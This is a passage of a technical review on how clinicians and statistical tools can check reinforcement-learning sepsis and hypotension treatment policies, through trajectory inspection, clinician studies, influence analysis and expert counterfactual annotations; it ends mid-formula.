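An intensive-care doctor who learns that a policy withholds all treatment at a blood pressure of 45 mmHg knows that the policy is unsafe, whatever its estimated value and even if the records contain no such patient. The main attraction of the purely human approach is that experts can use their knowledge of drugs and disease to judge treatments that nobody in the records received, for which off-policy evaluation has no data.

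Before judging a policy, an expert must find out what it does. Researchers can restrict the policy to a form that people can read, explain an opaque policy after training, or show how the policy would treat particular patients.

### Readable policies and explained ones

In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), an algorithm sorted the moments when staff had to decide on treatment into 33 clusters. The resulting policy was short enough to summarise in one figure, beside the treatments that staff had given. The researchers could therefore discuss each case with clinicians, who judged whether a recommendation made sense or might result from confounding.

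Another readable form is the decision tree, which reaches a recommendation through a series of questions such as "is the patient over 65?". *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (2021) represents policies this way and can limit the number of questions. With at most three yes-or-no questions per patient, a tree has no more than eight end points, and a doctor can check them all in a few minutes. But the best policy may have no readable structure, so the limit may exclude it. A doctor can't tell from reading the tree how much worse it performs than the best policy.

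The alternative is to leave the policy opaque and explain its decisions. *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care* (2021) trained a second model to imitate the policy's discharge decisions and listed the measurements the imitator relied on most. The second model imitated the policy closely, and the list looked clinically sensible. The list also overlapped with the measurements that best predicted clinicians' own decisions, which the study presents as support for the policy. But such a list is weak evidence of safety because it doesn't show whether high or low values of a measurement favour discharge. A policy that discharged patients when their oxygen was dangerously low could produce the same list as one that waited for it to recover.

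### Trajectory Inspection

*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) proposed that experts look at patients' histories instead. The method suits policies that come with a model of how patients respond to treatment. Ji and colleagues tried it on their own reconstruction of the AI Clinician, using 20,090 admissions.

The method first chooses histories that are likely to expose a mistake. One search looks for unusually aggressive recommendations. In 15 of the 750 states, clinicians had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. The team picked one of these states that appeared 632 times in the training data. The most common treatment there was 30 millilitres of fluid, barely enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres plus a vasopressor, a combination clinicians had given six times. The other search looks for starting states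 from which the model predicts much better outcomes than patients actually had.

For each chosen patient, the computer then simulates five courses of treatment. At every four-hour step, it draws an action from the policy and the patient's next state from the model, until the stay ends or 20 steps have passed. The inspectors compare these simulations with the patient's actual vital signs, treatments and full clinical notes.

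The first patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors were gently removing fluid, but the policy restarted fluid and vasopressors, which would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. Her simulated blood pressure hardly responded to the vasopressors at the next step. In two of the five simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving them, although doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and monitor the patient before a transfer. The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died after choosing comfort care. In all five simulations he received a little fluid and vasopressor and was alive at 90 days, although neither could have treated the tumour.

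Two patients picked for being extreme can't show how common such faults are, so the team looked for the causes in the whole dataset. The early departures came partly from how the original study prepared the data. Records stopped after 20 steps, and for patients still in intensive care at that point, the code added a jump straight to survival or death. Because the model ignores how long a patient has been there, it spread these artificial endings over the whole stay, giving even critically ill patients some chance of leaving within hours. Ji and colleagues note that an earlier check of the model, which compared average lengths of stay, could easily miss this.

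The aggressive doses probably came from small samples. All six patients who had received the recommended treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who had received the common one. If the true survival rate were 92% for both treatments, all six would survive about 60% of the time, so the difference is very weak evidence that the recommended treatment is better. The algorithm did not account for sample size. Of the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, the algorithm recommended vasopressors in 87, whereas usual practice was to give none in 99.

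Among simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% had the patient still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% of such stays in the real data. The data included only the highest dose in each four-hour block, so a patient who came off the drug early in the last block still appeared to be on it at discharge.

The team suggested keeping the policy closer to practice where data are scarce, preparing the data differently, adding facts such as recent surgery and cancer to the patient's state, and reconsidering a reward that counts only survival. They didn't train or inspect a revised policy, so although the study shows that inspection can find faults, it doesn't show whether repeated rounds produce a safer policy. The team, which had one physician among its four members, also did the clinical reading itself. Still, most of their objections led to something that anyone with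 the data could check, which makes them more persuasive than expert opinion alone.

### What intensive-care clinicians thought of sepsis recommendations

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* tested reactions to a rebuilt AI Clinician whose estimated value was 83.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers asked 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system to think aloud while treating four patients from real records. The clinicians treated one patient without help, and for the other three they saw first a recommendation alone, then one with a chart of the measurements behind it, then one with a ranking of alternative treatments.

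Clinicians chose exactly what the AI recommended about 42% of the time when they could see its advice, and 33% of the time when they could not. Explanations made the tool seem more useful but did not raise agreement. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, two always accepted at least part of it, and three either accepted each recommendation in full or rejected it. The largest group, of twelve, often accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected another, for instance giving the fluid but postponing the vasopressor.

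The agreement rate can't measure how well the clinicians judged, because the researchers had deliberately picked moments when the AI departed from common practice, and nobody knows which treatments were right. The clinicians' reasons are more informative. Some clinicians pointed to real design faults. The system set its dose levels by how often each amount appeared in the records, so it could suggest 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Others would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. Eleven wanted bedside information that the system lacked, such as an ultrasound scan.

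Other objections were, in effect, that the advice was unusual. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, and one rejected its advice because "we never jump straight to vasopressors". According to the study, some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so that recommendation may have been correct.

In *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) asked three consultants what doses they would give, instead of asking for their approval. The consultants saw ten patient histories and entered their doses along with their uncertainty. The researchers then measured how often other doses fell within the consultants' ranges, comparing those in the original records with those of an AI Clinician-style policy and a new policy of their own.

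| | Recorded doses | AI Clinician-style policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid: average share of consultants whose range included the dose | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Fluid: doses outside all three ranges | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Vasopressor: average share of consultants whose range included the dose | 70% | 47% | 64% |
| Vasopressor: doses outside all three ranges | 3% | 23% | 3% |

The older policy's vasopressor doses stand out, which fits what Ji and colleagues found. But real doctors' fluid doses fell outside all three ranges more often than either policy's. Li and colleagues suggest that such a case may reflect something missing from the data. It could equally reflect disagreement among doctors. Li and colleagues call the study a small pilot, and each 3% in the table probably represents a single dose. The new policy also scored well partly because the researchers had trained it to stay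 close to clinicians' behaviour.

### Do clearer models help people catch mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment.

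People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they were no more likely to follow the model when it was right. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't.

The researchers suspected that the detail distracted people from the odd apartment. In the remaining experiment, participants gave their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Both findings apply readily to a panel of doctors. The doctors could write down their own treatment before seeing the policy's,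 and Trajectory Inspection already directs attention to unusual cases.

Professional knowledge doesn't remove the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. Deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, and the difference between those two losses could easily be chance.

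One biased model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density. A clinician could benefit from the heat map only by noticing that it highlighted bone, working out that the model was responding to age, and discounting the diagnosis. Heat maps have had little effect on clinicians' ordinary accuracy either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

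Results are better when an explanation states the fault outright. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) studied 818 people, mostly non-experts, who saw explanations of a loan model that had approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in testing. People understood the model better when the explanation gave each factor's effect explicitly than when they had to infer it. Those who understood the model better also saw more bias in it, and so trusted it less.

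Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed that true information about a discriminatory model can increase people's support for it. Their model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. Of the 83 laypeople in the study, one group saw only a candidate's profile and the prediction, a second also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw charts and similar candidates as well. Of the 28 people given the least information, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other groups. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest. The model's stated accuracy was 93.7%, but predicting that everyone would pass would have scored 94.8%.

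The content of an explanation matters more than its length. The loan explanations listed sex among the factors the model used, while most of the bar-exam material described only the data. A plain warning may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told to expect errors reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of the others. None of these experiments had experts judge a whole treatment policy, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a hospital panel could do so.

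### Familiar but wrong, unusual but right

Experts judge a policy against what they already believe, which favours policies that resemble current practice. Researchers do this too. The discharge study treated overlap with clinicians' reasoning as support for its policy, and *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* took similarity to past treatment as a sign that its method was robust. One clinician in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* suggested that matching a doctor's own decisions 95% of the time would be convincing evidence for a tool, although such a tool could improve on that doctor in at most 5% of decisions.

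This habit can lead experts to reject a better policy because it is unusual. The clinicians who refused to give vasopressors before fluid may have made this mistake, though nobody can tell from that study. Experts can also approve a harmful policy because it is familiar. Generous early fluid for sepsis may be an example, since the guidelines still suggest it despite some evidence of harm.

There is little direct evidence on the second mistake. A good test would be to give experts a conventional policy that trials had shown to be harmful and count how many approved it. The closest result comes from Kaufman and colleagues, whose participants perceived about one standard deviation less bias in a model when they expected it to give them a loan, or thought it would be right to refuse them. If doctors react similarly, agreeing with a policy's recommendations will make them less likely to look for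 its faults.

Trajectory Inspection can also miss a policy that copies a common bad habit among clinicians. Its search for aggressive treatments selects recommendations that clinicians rarely follow, so it would never select a common habit. Its search for surprising optimism might catch the problem, but only if the model also predicted much better outcomes than patients actually had.

Asking experts for their reasons partly solves this problem. An expert might object that a patient's blood pressure should have risen within half an hour, which is a claim about physiology that other people can check. An expert who says "We never do that" is only reporting a custom. A panel that recorded both kinds of objection, but let only the first kind block a policy, would reject fewer good policies.

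### Screening for gross errors

The best reply to these criticisms is that inspection only has to catch gross errors. For example, a doctor can recognise a tenfold overdose without being able to measure a policy's benefit.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and saw an invented AI recommendation for each. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, meaning an extreme overdose or underdose. In a pilot, other doctors had agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*.

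The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure was 92% when it included cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but no longer at the explanations or the patient's chart, so they probably recognised the danger from the dose itself. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. A policy that gave everyone 20% too much fluid would be much harder to catch.

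The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in ten were unsafe, about three-quarters of the ones the doctors stopped would be safe. An objection is therefore a good reason to investigate a policy, as Ji and colleagues did, but not to discard it immediately.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. Passing an expert inspection might therefore be enough for a policy that runs alongside doctors who treat patients without seeing its advice, but it would not be enough for a policy that controls a vasopressor pump.

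## How can experts check the records behind an estimate?

An expert who can't estimate a policy's value may still be able to tell whether one step in a patient's chart looks right. The 2020 influence method of Gottesman and colleagues relies on this, so it shows an expert only the records that most influence the estimate. In their study of low blood pressure, the method selected six of 6,863 steps for review.

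### Measuring influence

A record can be a patient's whole history or a single transition, meaning one step from a state and an action to the next state. If $\hat v$ is the estimate from all the records and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without record $j$, the record's total influence $I_j$ and normalised influence $\tilde I_j$ are

$$I_j = \hat v_{-j} - \hat v, \qquad \tilde I_j = \frac{|I_j|}{|\hat v|}$$

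The method flags any record whose normalised influence exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 5%.

Importance sampling gives the simplest case. The estimate is an average of $N$ weighted returns $w_jG_j$, one per patient, so removing patient $j$ changes it by

$$I_j = \frac{\hat v - w_jG_j}{N-1}$$

Suppose nine patients have weighted returns of 1 and a tenth has 11, giving an estimate of 2. Removing the tenth patient changes the estimate by (2 − 11)/9 = −1, a normalised influence of 50%. Removing any other patient changes it by (2 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.11, an influence of about 5.6%, so the method would flag all ten. With 99 weighted returns of 1 and one of 101, the estimate is still 2 and the large return still has an influence of 50%, but each of the others has an influence of only about 0.5%. The threshold therefore has to suit the size of the dataset.

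The percentage also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If the estimate is −0.5, a change of 0.05 is 10% of it. Adding 10 points to every patient's total would not change which policy is better, but the estimate would become 9.5 and the same change would be only about 0.5% of it. The blood-pressure study scored each step from −1 to 0, so a good policy has a value near zero, and a record's influence exceeds 5% of that value more easily. Comparing a record's influence with the gap between the new policy and current practice would avoid this problem.

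In fitted Q-evaluation, a single transition affects the predicted values of others. Gottesman and colleagues predicted the value of an action by averaging over its neighbours, the similar recorded states in which staff took the same action. Each neighbour contributes its reward plus the predicted value of what came next. If four neighbours contribute −2, −2, −2 and −6, the average is −3, and removing the last one raises it to −2. This also raises the predicted value of every earlier transition that led to a similar state, and so on back to the patients' first steps, which determine the estimate.

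A transition has the most influence when it has few neighbours, agrees with the evaluation policy and leads to unusually good or bad rewards. In a simulated navigation task, transitions in a thinly covered area had much more influence than those in a well-covered one, but only if they led towards a reward. The researchers derived formulas for the exact influence of every transition, because refitting the model once per transition would be far too slow for most datasets. These formulas take less computation than the evaluation itself.

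### Three verdicts

If no record exceeds the threshold, the estimate appears reliable, but Gottesman and colleagues stress that it could still be wrong in other ways. In the earlier example of grey-looking patients, removing any one patient changes a treatment's recovery rate by less than one percentage point. When confounding is spread over many records like this, no single record changes the estimate enough for the method to flag it.

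If some records exceed the threshold, an expert can judge whether each recorded action was likely to lead to the recorded next state. If the expert confirms all of these records, the researchers can have some confidence in the estimate. Otherwise, the researchers can reject the estimate, remove the doubtful records and recalculate, or limit their conclusions to patients whose predicted values don't depend on those records. Consecutive steps in one patient's history often have the same influence, because removing any of them breaks the chain that leads to the reward. When they do, the expert needs to see only one of them.

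The third verdict is that the records cannot be used to evaluate the policy. This happens when an influential transition leads to a dead end, a state in which nobody similar received the treatment that the policy would give next. Experts cannot repair a dead end, but researchers can use it to decide what data to collect. The check works only for models that average over neighbours. It does not reveal dead ends in linear regression, which produces a prediction for any state, or in importance sampling, which uses whole histories.

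### Four simulated cancer datasets

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the method on a simulator of tumour growth, where they could calculate a policy's true value. The evaluation policy gave chemotherapy for 15 months and then stopped it until month 30. The simulated doctors who produced the records followed this policy but chose at random 30% of the time.

| Dataset | Error of the estimate | Flagged transitions | Verdict |
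|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of records, predictable responses to treatment | Under 1% | None | Appears reliable |
| Fewer records, predictable responses | 38% | A sequence that ends in a dead end | Cannot be evaluated |
| Somewhat random responses | 8% | Several that follow the expected course of treatment | An expert would confirm them |
| More random responses, with extreme outliers | 23% | Some that start near the expected course and then leave it | An expert would reject them |

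The verdicts match the errors well, but no clinicians took part. The researchers supplied the expert's answers, and they could see the true expected course, which a doctor with real records could not. Four chosen examples also can't show how often the method would miss a bad estimate or raise a false alarm.

The researchers also compared three versions of importance sampling on a single cancer dataset, and the five most influential histories differed for each. An expert's approval of the records flagged for one estimator therefore does not apply to the data for another.

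### Six steps in intensive care

The clinical study used MIMIC-III patients with low blood pressure. The researchers learned a policy from 346 patient histories and evaluated it on another 346. The policy recommended the treatment staff had most often given in the 50 most similar recorded states, so it amounted to a tool for showing doctors common practice. The researchers estimated its value with fitted Q-evaluation, and six transitions exceeded the 5% threshold.

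In one flagged transition, the patient's blood pressure dropped sharply and nobody treated it. Removing this transition would have changed the estimate by 29%. An intensive-care specialist checked the chart and found that before and after the drop, the pressure was stable, the patient was alert and urine output was normal. The specialist concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. The researchers replaced that reading with the patient's last normal one, 80 mmHg, and repeated the analysis, which no longer flagged the transition.

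In another, the patient's level of consciousness fell suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but treatment began only at the next step. The intensivist blamed a wrong time stamp. The researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, and this flag disappeared as well. The paper includes charts of the other four transitions, two from the same patient, but no verdict on them.

A doctor could find these problems quickly, but a confidence interval would not have revealed them. The first problem may also reveal a weakness in how the researchers prepared the data. For each step, they kept the lowest blood pressure since the previous decision, so a single faulty reading could replace several good ones. They also added a decision point whenever the pressure fell below 60 mmHg and staff had made no other decision within an hour. A faulty reading could therefore make it look as if staff had chosen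 not to treat a patient in danger.

The study does not establish that the corrections made the estimate more accurate, because nobody knows the policy's true value. It is weak evidence of improvement that a flag disappeared after a correction, since replacing an extreme value with an ordinary one usually reduces the record's influence even if the extreme value was real. If the pressure did dip briefly, the researchers overwrote a true observation. The only reviewer belonged to the research team and had helped prepare the data. With no other reviewers and no set of unflagged records for comparison, we can't tell whether another intensivist would have agreed or how many errors a random sample would have contained.

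### Groups of records that hide one another

Removing records one at a time can miss a group that matters only in combination. For example, a weighted importance sampling estimate might use twelve patients, with a return of 1 for survival and 0 for death. Ten have a weight of 1, and five of them survived. The other two have a weight of 45 each, and both survived. The estimated survival rate is 95%. Removing both heavily weighted patients lowers it to 50%, but removing only one lowers it to 91%. That is a normalised influence of 4.3%, so the method flags nobody and the estimate appears reliable.

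For any group of patients $S$, with $W$ the sum of all the weights, the change is

$$\hat v_{-S} - \hat v = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} w_j(\hat v - G_j)}{W - \sum_{j \in S} w_j}$$

Removing one of the two patients reduces the denominator, which is the remaining weight, from 100 to 55, but removing both reduces it to 10, which magnifies the change. Experts could have detected this problem from the effective sample size, which is only about 2.5 out of 12, so it makes sense to report both measures.

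Statisticians have studied the same problem in regression. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) defines the most influential set as the group of records whose removal changes a result most. Such groups can be very small. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing 15 of more than 16,500 households from a microcredit trial produces a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. Testing every possible group is infeasible, since even testing all groups of 10 among 100 records would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per group.

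Huang and colleagues compared several shortcuts. In one test, 1,000 points followed a downward slope, and ten distant points made the overall slope positive. Two methods that add up the influence of individual points picked only some of the ten and wrongly predicted that removing ten points could not reverse the slope. A greedy method, which removes the most influential point, refits the model and repeats, found all ten. It was the only method that passed every test. It would also work in the example above, because removing one of the two heavily weighted patients raises the other's influence to 45%.

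The greedy method can still fail. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with five points in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential group of three. The greedy method removes that point first, so it can never find the right group. The paper offers a fast, exact alternative for estimates where the effect of removing a group is a ratio of two sums. The algorithm starts with a guess at the largest possible change, uses it to score every record, selects the highest-scoring group, and calculates the change that removing this group would cause. That change becomes the next guess, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the group stays the same.

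Konrad and Kuschnig developed their method for regression, but the formula above has the same form. Their method should also work for weighted importance sampling, as long as the estimated behaviour probabilities stay fixed when records are removed. Fitted Q-evaluation has no such simple form, so the greedy method is probably more practical there.

A group of records can be influential without anything being wrong with it. Every dataset has a most influential group, and removing the patients with the best results will always make a policy look worse. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) notes that existing methods measure how much a result changes but offer little guidance on what the change means. An expert still has to examine the group, preferably reviewing all the charts together, because an error shared by several charts may not be noticeable in any one of them.

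Some damaging errors may look normal even then. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, used influence to choose which records an attacker should alter. They limited the size of each change so that the altered records would not stand out, but changing 3% to 5% of the recorded states still caused errors of more than 340% in the estimated value of an HIV treatment policy. Accidental errors are unlikely to be this harmful, because nobody chose them to do the most damage. Of the five estimators tested, weighted importance sampling was among the more robust and a weighted doubly robust estimator was among the least robust.

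### Correcting records without biasing the estimate

The question experts are asked can bias the estimate. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 200 through a rare reaction, and the records contain 200 patients who took it, one of whom died this way. That death may well have a large influence on the estimate. If researchers ask a doctor whether the drug is likely to cause this reaction, the doctor will correctly say no, and if they then delete the record, the estimated risk falls to zero. It is safer to ask whether the death happened as recorded.

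Importance sampling has a similar problem, because its occasional huge weights help make it unbiased. If the true value in the ten-patient example is 2, deleting the return of 11 because it looks extreme halves a correct estimate.

Experts can also introduce bias by checking some records more closely than others. Only records that agree with the evaluation policy can have much influence on its estimated value, so the expert checks those. The estimate for current practice, usually a plain average over all patients, may go unchecked. In *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, André (2022) studied a comparable habit among psychologists and found that removing outliers separately within each experimental group produces unacceptably many false positives. One remedy is to turn each correction into a rule and apply it to every record. For example, if a single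 low reading between two normal ones counts as an error in the flagged chart, it should count as an error in every other chart.

Blinding the expert to the estimate, the policy's recommendation, and whether the record makes the policy look better or worse also helps. It helps keep a doctor who hopes the policy will succeed from being stricter with the records that count against it. Blinding can't work perfectly, because any intensivist will guess that an untreated drop in blood pressure lowers the score. Mixing in some unflagged charts would make guessing harder and show how often the expert finds errors in ordinary records.

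But deleting unusual records is unsafe even with blinding. Karch (2023) showed that removing outliers almost always biases estimates and invalidates confidence intervals, even when the removal procedure ignores the hypothesis. *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal* (2017) found that 95% intervals calculated as if the removed points had never existed were accurate when the outlier was obvious, but unreliable when it was harder to tell from the other data. The paper's corrected intervals shift back towards the removed point to allow for the possibility that it was genuine.

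These results concern records removed by a statistical rule. An expert who sees in the original monitor trace that a sensor had come loose has new evidence, which makes correcting the record much easier to justify. If the only evidence is that the reading looks odd, researchers should at least publish the estimate with and without the correction. A policy that beats current practice only after the correction needs to be evaluated on new data.

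### Checking concepts instead of records

Later research has mostly taken other directions. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) compares patients with typical cases, so experts can see which kinds of patients make an estimate uncertain. *RL-IF* (2026) measures how training data affect what a system learns over many later rounds, which helps improve a policy rather than check an estimate of its value.

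*Concept-Driven Off Policy Evaluation* (Majumdar, Teversham and Parbhoo, 2024) comes closest to the original aim. It replaces the full patient state with readable concepts, such as whether the amount of virus in the blood is above some level. The importance weights then depend on how often each policy chooses a treatment given those concepts. Patients with the same concept values count as alike, so fewer of them get extreme weights. An expert can examine the concepts that cause the most variance and replace any that seem wrong, and each replacement affects many records at once.

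The researchers tested concept-based estimates on records of MIMIC-III patients with low blood pressure, evaluating a policy that gave vasopressors more aggressively than staff had. When they used 15 measurements as concepts, each divided into ten levels, the variance was about a tenth of that from ordinary importance sampling. Using concepts learned by an algorithm reduced the variance further. In a simulated task with a known true value, the concept-based estimates were more biased than ordinary ones but had a smaller total error. For the real patients, the researchers could measure only variance, so those estimates may be more stable without being more accurate.

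The researchers tested expert corrections without having an expert judge individual cases. Variance was highest among patients with low urine output, so for patients who produced 30 millilitres an hour or less, they replaced the concepts with those from another version of the estimator. This reduced the variance by a further factor of 10 to 100. Going back to the full patient state for the same patients worked less well.

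Even when concepts are readable, a clinician still needs to interpret them. In one example in the paper, a very low level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, is taken as a sign of acute kidney injury, but kidney injury normally raises creatinine.

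## Can experts' predictions of untried actions improve an estimate?

Checking influential records can remove errors from the data, but it can't supply outcomes for treatments that nobody gave. If a patient with a blood pressure of 58 mmHg received fluid, an intensivist may still have a good idea of how likely recovery would have been with a vasopressor. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, proposed collecting such counterfactual annotations and combining them with the records. They recommend doing this only after a policy has passed every check on past data, because experts' time is expensive.

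### How a correct prediction can spoil an estimate

Tang and Wiens use a small example to show why adding an annotation to the data as one more record fails. In a medical version, half of all patients are mildly ill and recover whatever the staff do, and the other half are severely ill and never recover. Every policy therefore has a true value of 1/2. The staff have always given fluid, and the records contain one patient of each kind. The new policy would give a vasopressor to mildly ill patients and fluid to severely ill ones.

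Suppose a doctor correctly says that the mild patient would also have recovered with a vasopressor, and the researchers add this as a third record. The staff now appear to have given mild patients each treatment half the time. Importance sampling therefore gives the annotation a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, the mild patient's real record a weight of 0, and the severe patient's record a weight of 1. The estimated recovery rate is

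$$\frac{2\times 1 + 0\times 1 + 1\times 0}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The estimate is too high because the data now contain two mild patients for every severe one. With a million patients of each kind, and one annotation for each mild patient, the estimate would still be 2/3. This could easily happen in practice if doctors predicted outcomes for straightforward patients but declined to guess about difficult ones.

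The remedy is to give each patient a total weight of 1, however many predictions the doctor makes. The mild patient's real outcome gets a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the annotation gets $1-\alpha$. The severe patient has no annotation, so their real outcome keeps a weight of 1. Among mild patients, fluid now makes up a share $\alpha$ of the weighted data, and the vasopressor makes up $1-\alpha$.

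The new policy never gives mild patients fluid, so the mild patient's real outcome gets zero weight. It always gives them a vasopressor, so importance sampling divides the annotation by the vasopressor's share, $1-\alpha$, which cancels the annotation's weight. The mild patient therefore contributes 1 and the severe patient 0, so the average is 1/2, which is correct for any value of $\alpha$.

### The weighted estimator

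In general, let $c_i^a$ be patient $i$'s real outcome if $a$ is the action the staff took, and the annotation if $a$ is another action. The weights $w_i^a$ sum to one for each patient, and an action without an annotation gets zero. The estimator is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a w_i^a\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s_i)}{\pi_b^+(a\mid s_i)}\,c_i^a$$

where $\pi_b^+(a\mid s)$ is the average weight that action $a$ receives among patients in state $s$. It replaces the behaviour policy in ordinary importance sampling.

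Tang and Wiens prove that this estimator is unbiased if the annotations are right on average for every state and action, and if every action the evaluation policy may take has either real outcomes or annotations. The second condition is weaker than the usual support condition, which is the main attraction of the method.

If the doctor annotates every untried action and all actions get equal weight, the formula becomes much simpler. Each patient contributes the real outcome times the new policy's probability of choosing the action taken, plus each annotation times the new policy's probability of choosing the annotated action. Researchers then don't need to estimate how likely the staff were to choose each action. The variance is also never higher than that of ordinary importance sampling if the annotations are right on average and vary as much as real outcomes do.

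For a sequence of decisions, the equal-weight version works backwards from the last step:

$$v_t = \pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)\,(r_t + \gamma v_{t+1}) + \sum_{a\neq a_t}\pi_e(a\mid s_t)\,g_t^a$$

Here $g_t^a$ is the annotation for action $a$ at step $t$, and $v$ is zero after the last step. The doctor must now predict what the total reward over the rest of the stay would have been if the team had taken action $a$ and then followed the new policy. When the recorded treatment departs from that policy, the estimate uses this prediction in place of the rewards that would have followed, so the patient's data still contributes.

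But the estimate may then contain very little real data. If staff match a deterministic policy half the time, treatment departs from the policy at the first step for half of the patients, and each of those patients contributes only a doctor's forecast of the whole stay.

### Results in a sepsis simulator

Tang and Wiens tested the method on 50 simulated datasets of 1,000 sepsis patients each, with rewards between −1 and 1. A computer supplied the annotations. In the ideal case, each annotation gave the expected result of taking the untried action and then following the new policy. In a more realistic case, it gave the expected result if usual care followed the action, which is what a doctor would probably assume. They then tried to correct the realistic annotations by using a model built from the records to estimate the difference between usual care and the new policy.

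| Use of annotations | Typical error of the estimate | Policies correctly classed as better or worse than current practice | Worse policies classed as at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 76.5% | 33.7% |
| Added as extra records | 0.128 | 50.0% | 11.6% |
| Weighted, ideal | 0.013 | 95.7% | 4.5% |
| Weighted, usual care assumed afterwards | 0.070 | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| The same, after correction | 0.028 | 90.1% | 4.2% |

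The last column matters most for safety. Adding annotations as extra records scored well there only because it rejected most policies, including 78.1% of the good ones. The corrected annotations did about as well as ideal ones at identifying worse policies. On a real ward, though, the correction would depend on a model fitted to records that barely cover the new policy, and the annotations were meant to make up for that poor coverage.

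The effective sample size rose from about 77 to 994 out of 1,000 both when the annotations were ideal and when they assumed the wrong later treatment, so it does not help detect bad annotations.

Random noise in the annotations did little harm, even when its standard deviation was 1. Missing annotations were a bigger problem. With four possible treatments, 1,000 patients and 72 hourly decisions, a complete set would take 216,000 predictions. Tang and Wiens suggest training a model on the predictions that doctors do make and using it to fill in the rest. This improved the results in the simulator.

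### Three ways to add annotations to a doubly robust estimate

Annotations that are wrong on average bias the weighted estimator. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that staff gave 20 of 100 patients a vasopressor and 14 of them recovered, and that the true recovery rate with the drug is 70%. Doctors predict that 80% of the other 80 patients would have recovered with it, which is ten points too high. With equal weights, the estimated value of always giving a vasopressor is (14 + 64)/100, or 78%. The bias is eight points because 80 of the 100 outcomes in the estimate are the doctors' predictions.

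In *CANDOR*, Mandyam and colleagues looked for an estimator that is less vulnerable to such mistakes. Researchers can use annotations in a doubly robust estimator's reward model, in its correction, or in both. If $\hat R$ is a model fitted to real outcomes alone and $\hat R^+$ is one fitted to real outcomes and annotations together, the three variants are

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}^+\text{-IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left[\hat R^+(s_i,\pi_e) + \frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\left(r_i-\hat R^+(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

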